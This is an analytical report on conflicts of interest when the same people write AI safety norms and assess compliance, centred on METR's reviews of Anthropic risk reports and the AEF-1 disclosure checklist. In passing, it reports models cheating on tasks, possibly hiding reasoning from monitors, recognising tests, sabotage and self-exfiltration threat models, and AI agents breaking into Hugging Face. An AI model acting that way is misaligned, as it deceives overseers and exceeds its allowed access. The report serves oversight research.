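# Authorship overlap between those who write AI norms and those who assess them

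## The two roles and how to measure their overlap

Companies that build advanced AI systems face a growing number of written expectations about safety. They write some of these themselves, and governments, standards committees and non-profit groups write others. A norm is any written rule or expectation for AI developers, such as a principle, company policy, code of practice, technical standard or law. An assessor is a person or organisation that judges whether developers or their systems meet a norm. Overlap occurs when the same person or organisation helps to write a norm and later assesses compliance with it. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has contributed to company safety policies and has reviewed some of the same companies.

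This overlap is not obviously bad. Separating rule-makers from judges is an old safeguard, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes it one of four principles for AI: "Those who set rules do not apply them." But few people understand AI systems well, and whoever drafted a rule may know best what it is for.

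### Who writes and who assesses

A developer's main norm is usually its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had one by May 2025. Governments pass laws and issue guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, has published a best-practice document on third-party evaluation. International standards committees write technical standards, including one from 2025 with requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that universities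 and campaign groups also write guidelines.

Assessment mostly starts inside the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards, while outsiders confirm or supplement their work. These outsiders are third-party assessors, meaning they are neither the developer nor its customer. They include specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, organisations that rate companies from public documents, firms that certify against a standard, and state institutes in Britain and the United States that have tested models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with agreed access to its systems and staff. Developers largely decide which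 private assessors get access, and often pay them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a voluntary accord between leading developers and the White House now endorses this arrangement.

"Assessment" is the broadest word for what all these people do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for two activities: evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Several forms of assessment recur in the debate:

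- A model test sets tasks for an AI system and records what it can do or tends to do. The result describes one version of one model, and bears on a norm only where the norm attaches some consequence to that result.
- A review checks a company against a policy, often one the company wrote for itself, using documents, interviews and sometimes technical records.
- An audit does similar work through a more formal process with predefined criteria, and usually offers more assurance than a review. In some industries the law requires one.
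- A certification is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard within a stated scope. Anthropic, for example, holds one for information security.
- A scorecard grades several companies side by side, mostly on public information, against criteria that the rater selects.

Accreditation sits one step above all of these. It is a formal check, by a separate body, that an assessor is competent and impartial.

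Authors do not use terms such as "audit" and "assurance" consistently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) limits "audit" to a check on outcomes, usually after deployment, and uses "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind them. Brundage and colleagues want an audit to cover the whole organisation throughout development. So the label on an assessment does not reliably indicate what the assessor did.

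The form of assessment matters for overlap because people exercise discretion at different points. A reviewer uses discretion when interpreting a vague commitment, and Homewood and colleagues warn that key commitments in safety frameworks can be subjective. In a model test, much of the discretion comes earlier, in choosing the tasks and deciding which score counts as worrying. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford's AI governance group, notes that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it can blur. Designing a test does not necessarily mean writing a norm, but the design becomes part of the rule if a law or framework makes the test result decisive.

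### Three levels of connection

The two roles are most closely connected when the same person drafts a safety framework or a clause in a code and later judges whether a developer complies with it. The connection is looser when one employee drafts and a colleague in the same organisation judges, and looser still when one organisation drafts and another judges, but the two share staff or funders.

Overlap in the strict sense means that the same person or organisation fills both roles. Shared staff and shared funders are ties, which may matter a good deal but affect assessment differently. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), as quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, describes "cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and company employees, who often hold similar views about where the risks of AI lie. Kalkar and colleagues fear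 that this will lead to a monoculture. A monoculture could weaken scrutiny even if no assessor had ever drafted a norm, which is a reason to count ties separately from overlap.

Some cases are hard to classify. Brundage and colleagues have more than forty authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. Their paper recommends a minimum level of auditing for frontier developers, so people who work for assessors helped write an expectation. The paper also states that authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer. A researcher could defensibly count METR itself as a writer or count only the METR employees named as authors, but totals based on different choices are not comparable.

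### What overlap might do to a judgement

There are four plausible effects, and they are hypotheses until somebody measures them.

Leniency is the usual concern. An author may not want to find that a framework has failed, or may read thin evidence generously because the design seemed sound on paper. The NTIA, a US government agency, observes that self-evaluators may be more forgiving than outsiders. It was discussing developers, however, and an outside author of a norm has less at stake than the company that made the product.

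Authors may also be too severe when they assess compliance with their own rules. They remember what they meant, and may hold a developer to that intention when the published wording is looser. Some may want to show that their rule can be enforced. Both leniency and severity can come from an intellectual conflict of interest, which is a non-financial stake in an idea or method one has publicly backed.

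A blind spot is a risk or failing that assessors miss because the criteria leave it out. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, California's and New York's laws on frontier AI don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI systems, and company policies cover them only partly. Someone who left a risk out of a norm because they thought it too minor is unlikely to look for it when assessing. But an outsider hired only to check compliance would miss it too. Homewood and colleagues separate a compliance review, which takes the framework as given, from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. The case that overlap causes blind spots is therefore strongest for adequacy reviews, or wherever assessors may widen their own scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommends that assessors disclose the assumptions that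 shaped their work, which would at least let others see what the assessors never considered.

Finally, overlap may improve assessors' judgement by giving them a drafter's expertise. A drafter may know which evidence a clause was meant to call for and where a company could satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. This is the main argument for overlap, and it should be tested in the same way as the concerns about overlap.

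The hypotheses predict different patterns of error. A false pass occurs when an assessor clears a developer that broke the norm, and a false fail occurs when an assessor faults one that complied. Leniency produces more false passes and fewer false fails, while severity does the reverse. Expertise should reduce both. Blind spots need not change either number, because the norm doesn't cover the problem. They show up only when someone compares the assessment with the harm that later occurs. These effects can coexist, since an author might be excellent at judging compliance with the clauses but poor at noticing what they left out.

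The risk from authorship overlap is easy to confuse with other threats to independence, which accountants have distinguished for years. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide to the profession's ethics code, lists self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. The self-review threat is the risk that people judge leniently, or fail to question, work they helped to produce. aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, written for students, extends this threat to work by a colleague in the same firm, which supports counting overlap by organisation as well as by person.

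Financial dependence gives a small assessor with one large client a reason to please that client, whoever wrote the rules. Familiarity grows from daily contact. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes this in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). He says embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends.

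Self-review and financial dependence can occur separately. A non-profit funded by philanthropy faces only the first if it assesses a company's framework that it helped to draft. An accounting firm faces only the second if the company pays it to assess a framework it had no part in drafting. The two can also occur together. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before Enron's collapse, and Brundage and colleagues recount that its consulting had put it in a position to audit work it had helped to design. Enron was also paying it about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so it is impossible to tell from the scandal how much harm self-review did by itself.

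The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pool money in a common assessment fund. This would make assessors less financially dependent on the companies, but it would do nothing about an assessor who wrote the rule. A cooling-off period would require people to wait before assessing an organisation they worked for or a rule they worked on, which deals more directly with familiarity and self-review.

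### Counting against chance

The simplest measure of overlap is the share of assessors who also wrote norms. On its own the share is hard to interpret, since in a small field some people would end up in both roles even if nobody favoured authors as assessors. The useful comparison is with the number expected by chance:

expected number in both roles = writers × assessors ÷ pool of qualified people

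If *W* of the *N* people in a qualified pool are writers, a person picked at random from the pool is a writer with probability *W*/*N*. If *A* assessors are picked this way, on average *A* × *W*/*N* of them will be writers.

In an invented field with 60 writers and 30 assessors, 18 people are both, so 60% of assessors are also writers. If both groups were drawn at random from a pool of 300 people, the expected overlap would be 60 × 30 ÷ 300 = 6, and 18 is three times that. Random draws would rarely produce an overlap outside about 2 to 10, so luck is a poor explanation. If the pool held only 100 people, the expected overlap would be 18, and the same count would not be unusual.

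| Pool of qualified people | Expected in both roles | 18 relative to chance | Qualified people who wrote no norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 3 times | 240 |
| 200 | 9 | 2 times | 140 |
| 100 | 18 | equal | 40 |
| 72 | 25 | 0.72 times | 12 |

Writers and assessors can in principle be counted from published names, but nobody publishes a list of everyone qualified to do the work. The size of that pool is in dispute because doubling it doubles the ratio of observed to expected overlap. The last row of the table uses a pool of 72, which is the number of people who hold at least one of the two roles (60 + 30 − 18). A researcher who counts only those people as qualified can never find more overlap than chance predicts, whatever the figures. The pool also has to include people who could have done the work and did not.

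The last column matters in practice because a rule that barred every writer from assessing would leave 240 candidates for 30 posts in the largest pool and 40 in the pool of 100. In the pool of 72 it would leave 12, and most of the work would go undone. A narrower rule, barring people only from assessing the norm they wrote, would exclude fewer candidates. The more narrowly people count the pool, the more they will tend to see overlap as unavoidable rather than as a choice.

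A count above the chance level does not prove favouritism, because prominent people get more invitations of every kind. Assessors may also lack independence even when the count is at the chance level. In the example, 60% of assessors are authors whichever pool is right, and any bias that comes from authorship would affect them. The count is also an upper limit on strict overlap, because some people in both roles may have written one norm and assessed another.

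Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated safety evaluation outside the companies, including roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute. This estimate counts only people in post, so it comes close to the trap just described. Fortune (2026) published an argument that most frontier safety expertise sits inside the developers, but that independent verification does not lack technical talent. Company staff cannot be third-party assessors of their own employer, however, and the cooling-off period determines how soon they can assess it after leaving. Brundage and colleagues would let recent leavers work as subcontractors with a narrow technical remit where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them.

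Including accountants, lawyers and security auditors would greatly enlarge the pool of potential assessors. Homewood and colleagues rate the four biggest accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI. They rate specialist evaluators the other way round, and suggest joint teams. Chiodo sets a stricter test, under which an audit team must match the development team role for role. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that auditing is concentrated in well-resourced settings, that evaluators from the Global South are consistently underrepresented, and that developers decide who gets access to their models. Any list of assessors will therefore leave out some capable people who have not had the chance to do the work.

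The sensible pool therefore depends on the job. Many auditors can check whether a company held the meetings and signed the documents that its framework requires, but far fewer can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The same number of people in both roles could be ordinary for the weapons test and surprisingly high for the document check.

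## Published records: METR's part in company safety policies and its reviews of the same companies

Published assessments may give some indication of whether people who write AI norms are lenient, severe or well-informed as assessors. Counting the people who do both cannot show this. METR has a long record of dated work in both roles, and that record is fullest for Anthropic.

### What METR wrote

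METR began as ARC Evals, the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the center, and it took its present name that December. A week after the announcement, it published the proposal now listed as *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

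An RSP is a safety framework that ties a developer's precautions to what its models can do. Under the proposal, a developer would test, for example, whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. If so, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't secure the weights, it would guard them as well as it could and stop developing models with such capabilities until its security improved.

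ARC Evals wanted every RSP to cover limits on capability, protections, evaluation, the response when a model passes a limit, and accountability, and offered sample wording for each. Accountability included opportunities for third-party critique, so ARC Evals helped define a role that it would later fill. METR credits Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" of RSPs, and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter, who is now METR's president, for help with framing and language.

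Anthropic published its first RSP in the same month. In the announcement, it thanked ARC Evals for expertise supporting the commitments, particularly on testing whether models can act autonomously, and for originating the broader framework that inspired the company's approach. Anthropic's board approved the policy, and neither the policy nor the announcement names ARC Evals as the drafter of any clause. METR's documented contribution is the general design and advice on the contents.

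Karnofsky connects the two organisations more closely. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of RSPs, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, focusing mainly on its RSP, and led development of the third version. He also co-authored the first Anthropic risk report that METR reviewed.

METR's later policy work is more descriptive. In February 2025 it listed the safety policies of eight companies, and it has since published and updated an analysis of their common elements. Longterm Wiki's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (METR Analysis)* describes the analysis as a synthesis of what the policies share and where they diverge. Describing common practice differs from writing a norm, but a company or regulator may treat the common elements as the minimum expected.

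METR has also advised governments. Between June 2023 and March 2025 it sent comments to five US bodies, including the standards agency NIST and the White House science office. Agencies can ignore comments, so these are weak evidence that METR helped write government norms. A paid contract with the European AI Office is a closer connection, since METR says it supports the office's "approach and technical methods" for assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

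METR counts as a writer of AI norms if helping to originate a type of policy is enough, but the case is weaker if a writer must have drafted the particular text. The distinction affects what its reviews can show, because METR has an intellectual stake in responsible scaling policies (RSPs) being a sound idea but a much smaller one in whether Anthropic's staff argued well in a particular document.

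### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a company's written argument about how dangerous its models are. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible future obligations under the company's RSP. They argue there was very little risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take harmful actions on their own that contribute substantially to a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging safety research or copying themselves out of the company's control.

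In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from alignment tests and some of the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR needed to rely on.

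Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that such training pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

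Building on this point, METR also objected that Opus 4 might pursue simple misaligned goals without writing about them, and that it might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. These objections did not change METR's overall view, which rested partly on the model's limited abilities.

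METR managed to interview only one employee to test the checklist answers, and it could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing went into the models. A few METR staff had also commented informally on earlier drafts before the official review began, which created a small self-review threat separate from anything METR wrote in 2023.

In March 2026 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted text and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk from the model was "very low but not negligible" but had two major disagreements with the report's argument.

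METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough. It expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios, and it knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though its methods for detecting cheating were not identical. METR recorded its position as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

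The other disagreement was about capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior researcher. It reported that none of them believed the model could be made to do so within three months. Five had at first given a more positive answer and changed it after Anthropic followed up. METR did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. It added that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

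The survey became the main subject of the third review, which METR published in May 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger that AI could automate research and development, including research on AI itself. METR reviewed this section along with a non-public supplement that contained the survey questions. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone.

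METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasons:

- The lowest answer available on the crucial question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, the probability could have been anywhere from zero to just under a half.
- The title and introduction told employees that the survey would help to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
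- Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk.
- METR's own randomised trials of AI tools had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.
- One of the five people whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question afterwards, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

METR learned about the missing answer through correspondence with Anthropic. Two months earlier, in its March review, METR had repeated the mistake by writing that all five people changed to negative answers. Better access is a more plausible explanation for the correction than METR suddenly becoming less lenient.

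METR still accepted that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report in October, and returned to automated research in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

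METR also questioned the wording of Anthropic's public report. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

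Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

### Testing the record for leniency

METR revised its first three reviews after Anthropic changed, or promised to change, the reports. The table below uses METR's own labels. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

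| Review | Significant issues, before and after revision | Minor issues, before and after revision | Position on low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | Agreed |
| March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | Agreed |
| May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | Agreed, using evidence from outside the report |

The May review covered one section and the others covered whole reports, so the rows do not show a trend in strictness. The fall within each row could reflect good reviewing or successful negotiation. For October, METR published only the final version and gave the earlier totals. For March and May, it published both versions and listed what it had removed. METR (2026) also tells readers of the March review to rely on the earlier version, which covers the report as METR first received it, and a reviewer trying to protect the company would be unlikely to do that.

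An assessor who was lenient about everything would not have published the May review either. A narrower kind of leniency is harder to rule out, because METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion every time, including once when it found the company's evidence inadequate. Whether that was lenient depends on what the framework requires. If it requires the risk to be low, METR had reasonable grounds to say that it was. If it requires the company to show that the risk is low, the May findings amount to a fail, even though METR agreed with the conclusion.

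Repeated agreement is weak evidence that a reviewer is lenient. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts every claim of low risk, while an impartial one accepts 90% of them because most models so far really have been low-risk. Four acceptances in a row, counting the November review, would be about 1.5 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.9⁴) from the lenient reviewer. Someone who started at even odds would end up about 60% confident that the reviewer was lenient. Even that is too high, because the March and May reviews covered the same model and shared some material.

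The published record may also be selective. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the March and May reviews, though METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. A veto would therefore have been easy to notice, but a reviewer who knows the company can veto a review may soften the text in advance. METR reports that in March it rephrased one minor issue to protect confidential information, and that in October and May Anthropic's pre-publication check changed nothing. By November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

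The terms can differ even within a few months. For a short assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Readers cannot infer from METR's name on a document how much control the company had over the wording.

The biggest gap is the lack of a published parallel review by an outside team that had the same access as METR and no part in developing RSPs. Anthropic's internal reviewers examined some of the same reports, but they work for the company. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether METR raised more or fewer objections than an unconnected assessor would have.

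Some evidence suggests that METR's expertise improved the reviews. Its question about training pressure exposed a wrong or at least overconfident answer, and its criticism of the survey drew on experience that few auditors have. But METR gained that experience by testing models and running trials, and nothing in the reviews shows that it did better because it had helped to invent RSPs. The reviews therefore support using specialists more than using people who write the norms.

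### Criticism of the framework itself

An author's intellectual stake should most affect how it assesses assumptions it shares with the company. METR comes closest to challenging one in its May review. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research and that this was enough to consider the risk low. METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate progress while people still chose the overall direction. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, the dangers Anthropic described could still arise. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator of automation in other dangerous fields.

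These objections concern whether a company's policy is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. A company could apply a full-automation test perfectly and still miss the danger that METR described. In the November finding, by contrast, the early warning threshold is taken as given, and the dispute is over whether the models had crossed it.

In its reviews from October 2025 to May 2026, METR does not address whether capability thresholds are a sound basis for controlling risk, or whether a company should write its own risk report and choose who reviews it. In October, METR rated as sufficient the reasoning that low risk across nine listed pathways meant low sabotage risk overall. It noted in passing that the report left out biological weapons and politically biased content. This is consistent with a blind spot, but also with METR's assignment, which was to assess an argument about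 sabotage.

METR has been more critical of such approaches elsewhere. The 2023 proposal warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that tests might miss dangers or raise constant false alarms. In January 2025 METR argued that testing models before release is not an adequate framework for managing risk. METR's staff can evidently see weaknesses in ideas close to their own. The reviews may be narrow because of their assigned scope, and a broader assignment would help show whether authorship also plays a part.

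Karnofsky criticises the original design more strongly than METR's reviews do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that the 2023 text overestimated how well capability tests would inform the world about risk. He gives the example of Anthropic, which turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that certain risks were low. More than nine months later, after considerable research, it still lacked compelling evidence that those risks were high. He had expected a clearer line between low and high risk but now thinks there is a wide grey zone.

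Here an author found fault with his own norm. But he favoured a policy with fewer hard commitments, and he was working for the company that the commitments bound. He argues that rigid promises can divert staff from more important safety work, and he may well be right. The case shows that people can revise their views on norms they wrote, but not how much of his change of view came from experience and how much from his employment.

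### Personal ties and the dispute of September 2026

METR has tried hardest to separate itself from the companies financially. It states that most of its income comes from donations, that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and that it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its funders include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. It does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as for assessments. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it is less likely to need any one company's goodwill to survive, though it still needs the companies' goodwill for access to their models.

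METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. The policy includes a "reasonable person" test. Tests of this kind depend on how a connection would look to a sensible outsider rather than whether the assessor feels biased. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

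In its October 2025 and March 2026 reviews, METR described in detail its confidentiality agreement, its access and Anthropic's rights over publication. It did not mention that it had helped develop RSPs, the kind of policy for which the first report was practice. That information is easy to find elsewhere, and METR says in its description of itself that it prototyped the approach.

The public argument in September 2026 was mostly about personal ties. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

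The reply answers the charge that an investigator was married to a board member of the organisation under investigation. It doesn't address when discussions about the seat began, which would also matter under a strict conflict rule. Curi's account contains no evidence that the marriage affected the findings. The concern is about familiarity and personal interest, and it would be just as serious if neither spouse had ever written a norm.

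Christiano's career shows how one person can move between the roles. METR credits him with much of the design of RSPs in 2023. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and conduct tests of advanced models. That September METR sent the institute comments on its draft guidance about misuse. Two years later he joined the OpenAI foundation's board. These moves are not clearly overlap in the strict sense, because government tests of a model's capabilities do not necessarily judge compliance with an RSP, and a board member oversees a developer from within rather than as a third party.

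AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. She notes that an Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR. But METR lists 25 technical staff outside its leadership. One person's marriage would justify taking that person off one investigation but would not by itself disqualify the others. Shared offices and friendships are harder to handle this way because they may affect most of the team.

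Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay responds to Anthropic's commitment to host embedded assessors, for which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave METR as an example. On independence, Gyges compares METR with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges praises METR's candour about its ties but thinks its disclosure understates the problem.

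The criticism of METR's independence has merit by the standard applied to accountants. The May review is good evidence against the stronger claim that a closely connected assessor will not publish serious criticism. The staffing argument may weaken as METR spends its new money, although trained assessors take time to find.

Gyges's point about authority has the strongest support in METR's own documents. Anthropic decided what METR could see, could veto two of the reviews, and later removed much of the evidence from a third publication. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Zvi (2026) commented on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. None of these limits arose because METR helped write RSPs. An assessor with no connection to the policy would have faced them too, unless it had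 a right of access that did not depend on Anthropic's consent.

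## Conflict disclosures: the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard and its use

METR discloses its ties to AI companies under its own conflict policy. Another assessor could have the same ties and not disclose them, so readers would struggle to compare the two. In December 2025 a group of evaluators published a shared standard with a disclosure checklist. Some of the organisations that helped write the standard were among the first to use it, and each fills in the checklist for its own work.

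### The Forum and its standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that evaluate AI systems from outside the companies that build them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman counts twelve members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). They include METR, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

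The Forum's published standard, AEF-1, is titled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff contributed to the standard, which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR was also still helping companies develop their safety frameworks, and its staff had contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about their dangerous-capability tests. METR therefore had a part in rules for company policies, for company test reports and for its own independence.

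AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, sets out the provisions that matter most for conflicts of interest:

- On control, the standard has this condition: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose AI the evaluator is examining.
- On disclosure in general, the condition is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
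- On ownership, an evaluator must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the system provider holds in it.
- On employment, the evaluator must say whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

The condition on control is a prohibition, but the others allow a serious conflict as long as the evaluator reports it. Most disclosure rules work this way, and it suits a field with few experts because an evaluator with a conflict can still do the work and readers can decide how much to trust it.

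AEF-1 mostly sets rules for assessors rather than developers, so when Transluce or METR fills in the checklist, it is regulating itself. The self-review threat is still present, but it arises earlier than in METR's reviews of Anthropic, because an organisation that helps to choose the questions can be lenient towards itself while answering them truthfully.

### How evaluators have filled it in

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) cites three early uses of AEF-1. Transluce used it for an evaluation on mental health, METR for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and the biosecurity group SecureBio in its principles. It is normal for those who write a new standard to adopt it first, but this means that much of the early experience with the checklist comes from organisations that contributed to it.

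METR's Frontier Risk Report included an evaluation of OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found that someone credited for work on evaluations and infrastructure had recently left OpenAI to join METR. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show this, even if every answer is true, because the employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the evaluated company at the same time.

He found a similar case at Transluce. A co-author of its mental health report, which evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people. OpenAI also lists this person as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, its published account of the model's abilities and risks. Of all his examples, this comes closest to a self-review threat, because someone who had contributed to OpenAI's safety work on a model later helped evaluate it from outside. But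 the two pieces of work dealt with different risks, which weakens the threat.

The best-known example comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own account of its process, so METR disclosed them even though the employment question did not require it. The "reasonable person" test in METR's own policy is broader than that question and could cover job talks.

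Job talks give an evaluator a reason to please the company. How much they matter depends on the person's part in the work and on whether the talks began before the team had settled its conclusions. It isn't obvious which findings would have pleased Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. But Bak-Coleman describes the assessment as "pre-IPO", meaning before a planned sale of shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose research is accelerating.

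METR was more thorough in disclosing Anthropic's influence over the text. It disclosed the redactions, could say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says its descriptions cover every redaction that was important for its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. It could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers can therefore see roughly where Anthropic intervened, though they can't see most of the evidence.

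### Bak-Coleman's five criticisms

To show what the checklist could miss, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who starts an AI company with his sister, using money from their father. The man gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave up. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if his findings are harsh. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

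AEF-1 has a general condition that evaluators disclose relevant conflicts, and an evaluator who kept all this quiet would break it on any ordinary reading. Its weakness is that it relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, when a checklist is meant to remind them of what they might overlook or prefer not to mention.

The lack of a look-back period is the best supported of his five criticisms. The employment question is plainly worded, and he has real cases in which it missed something. He contrasts the question with the policy of the science journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. He says that the medical journal *JAMA* also has a look-back rule and that he has never read a conflict policy without one. Under a rule like *PNAS*'s, METR would have had to disclose its colleague's recent job at OpenAI. The rule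 would cover job talks only if negotiations count as an interest, so a separate question about pending offers would be safer.

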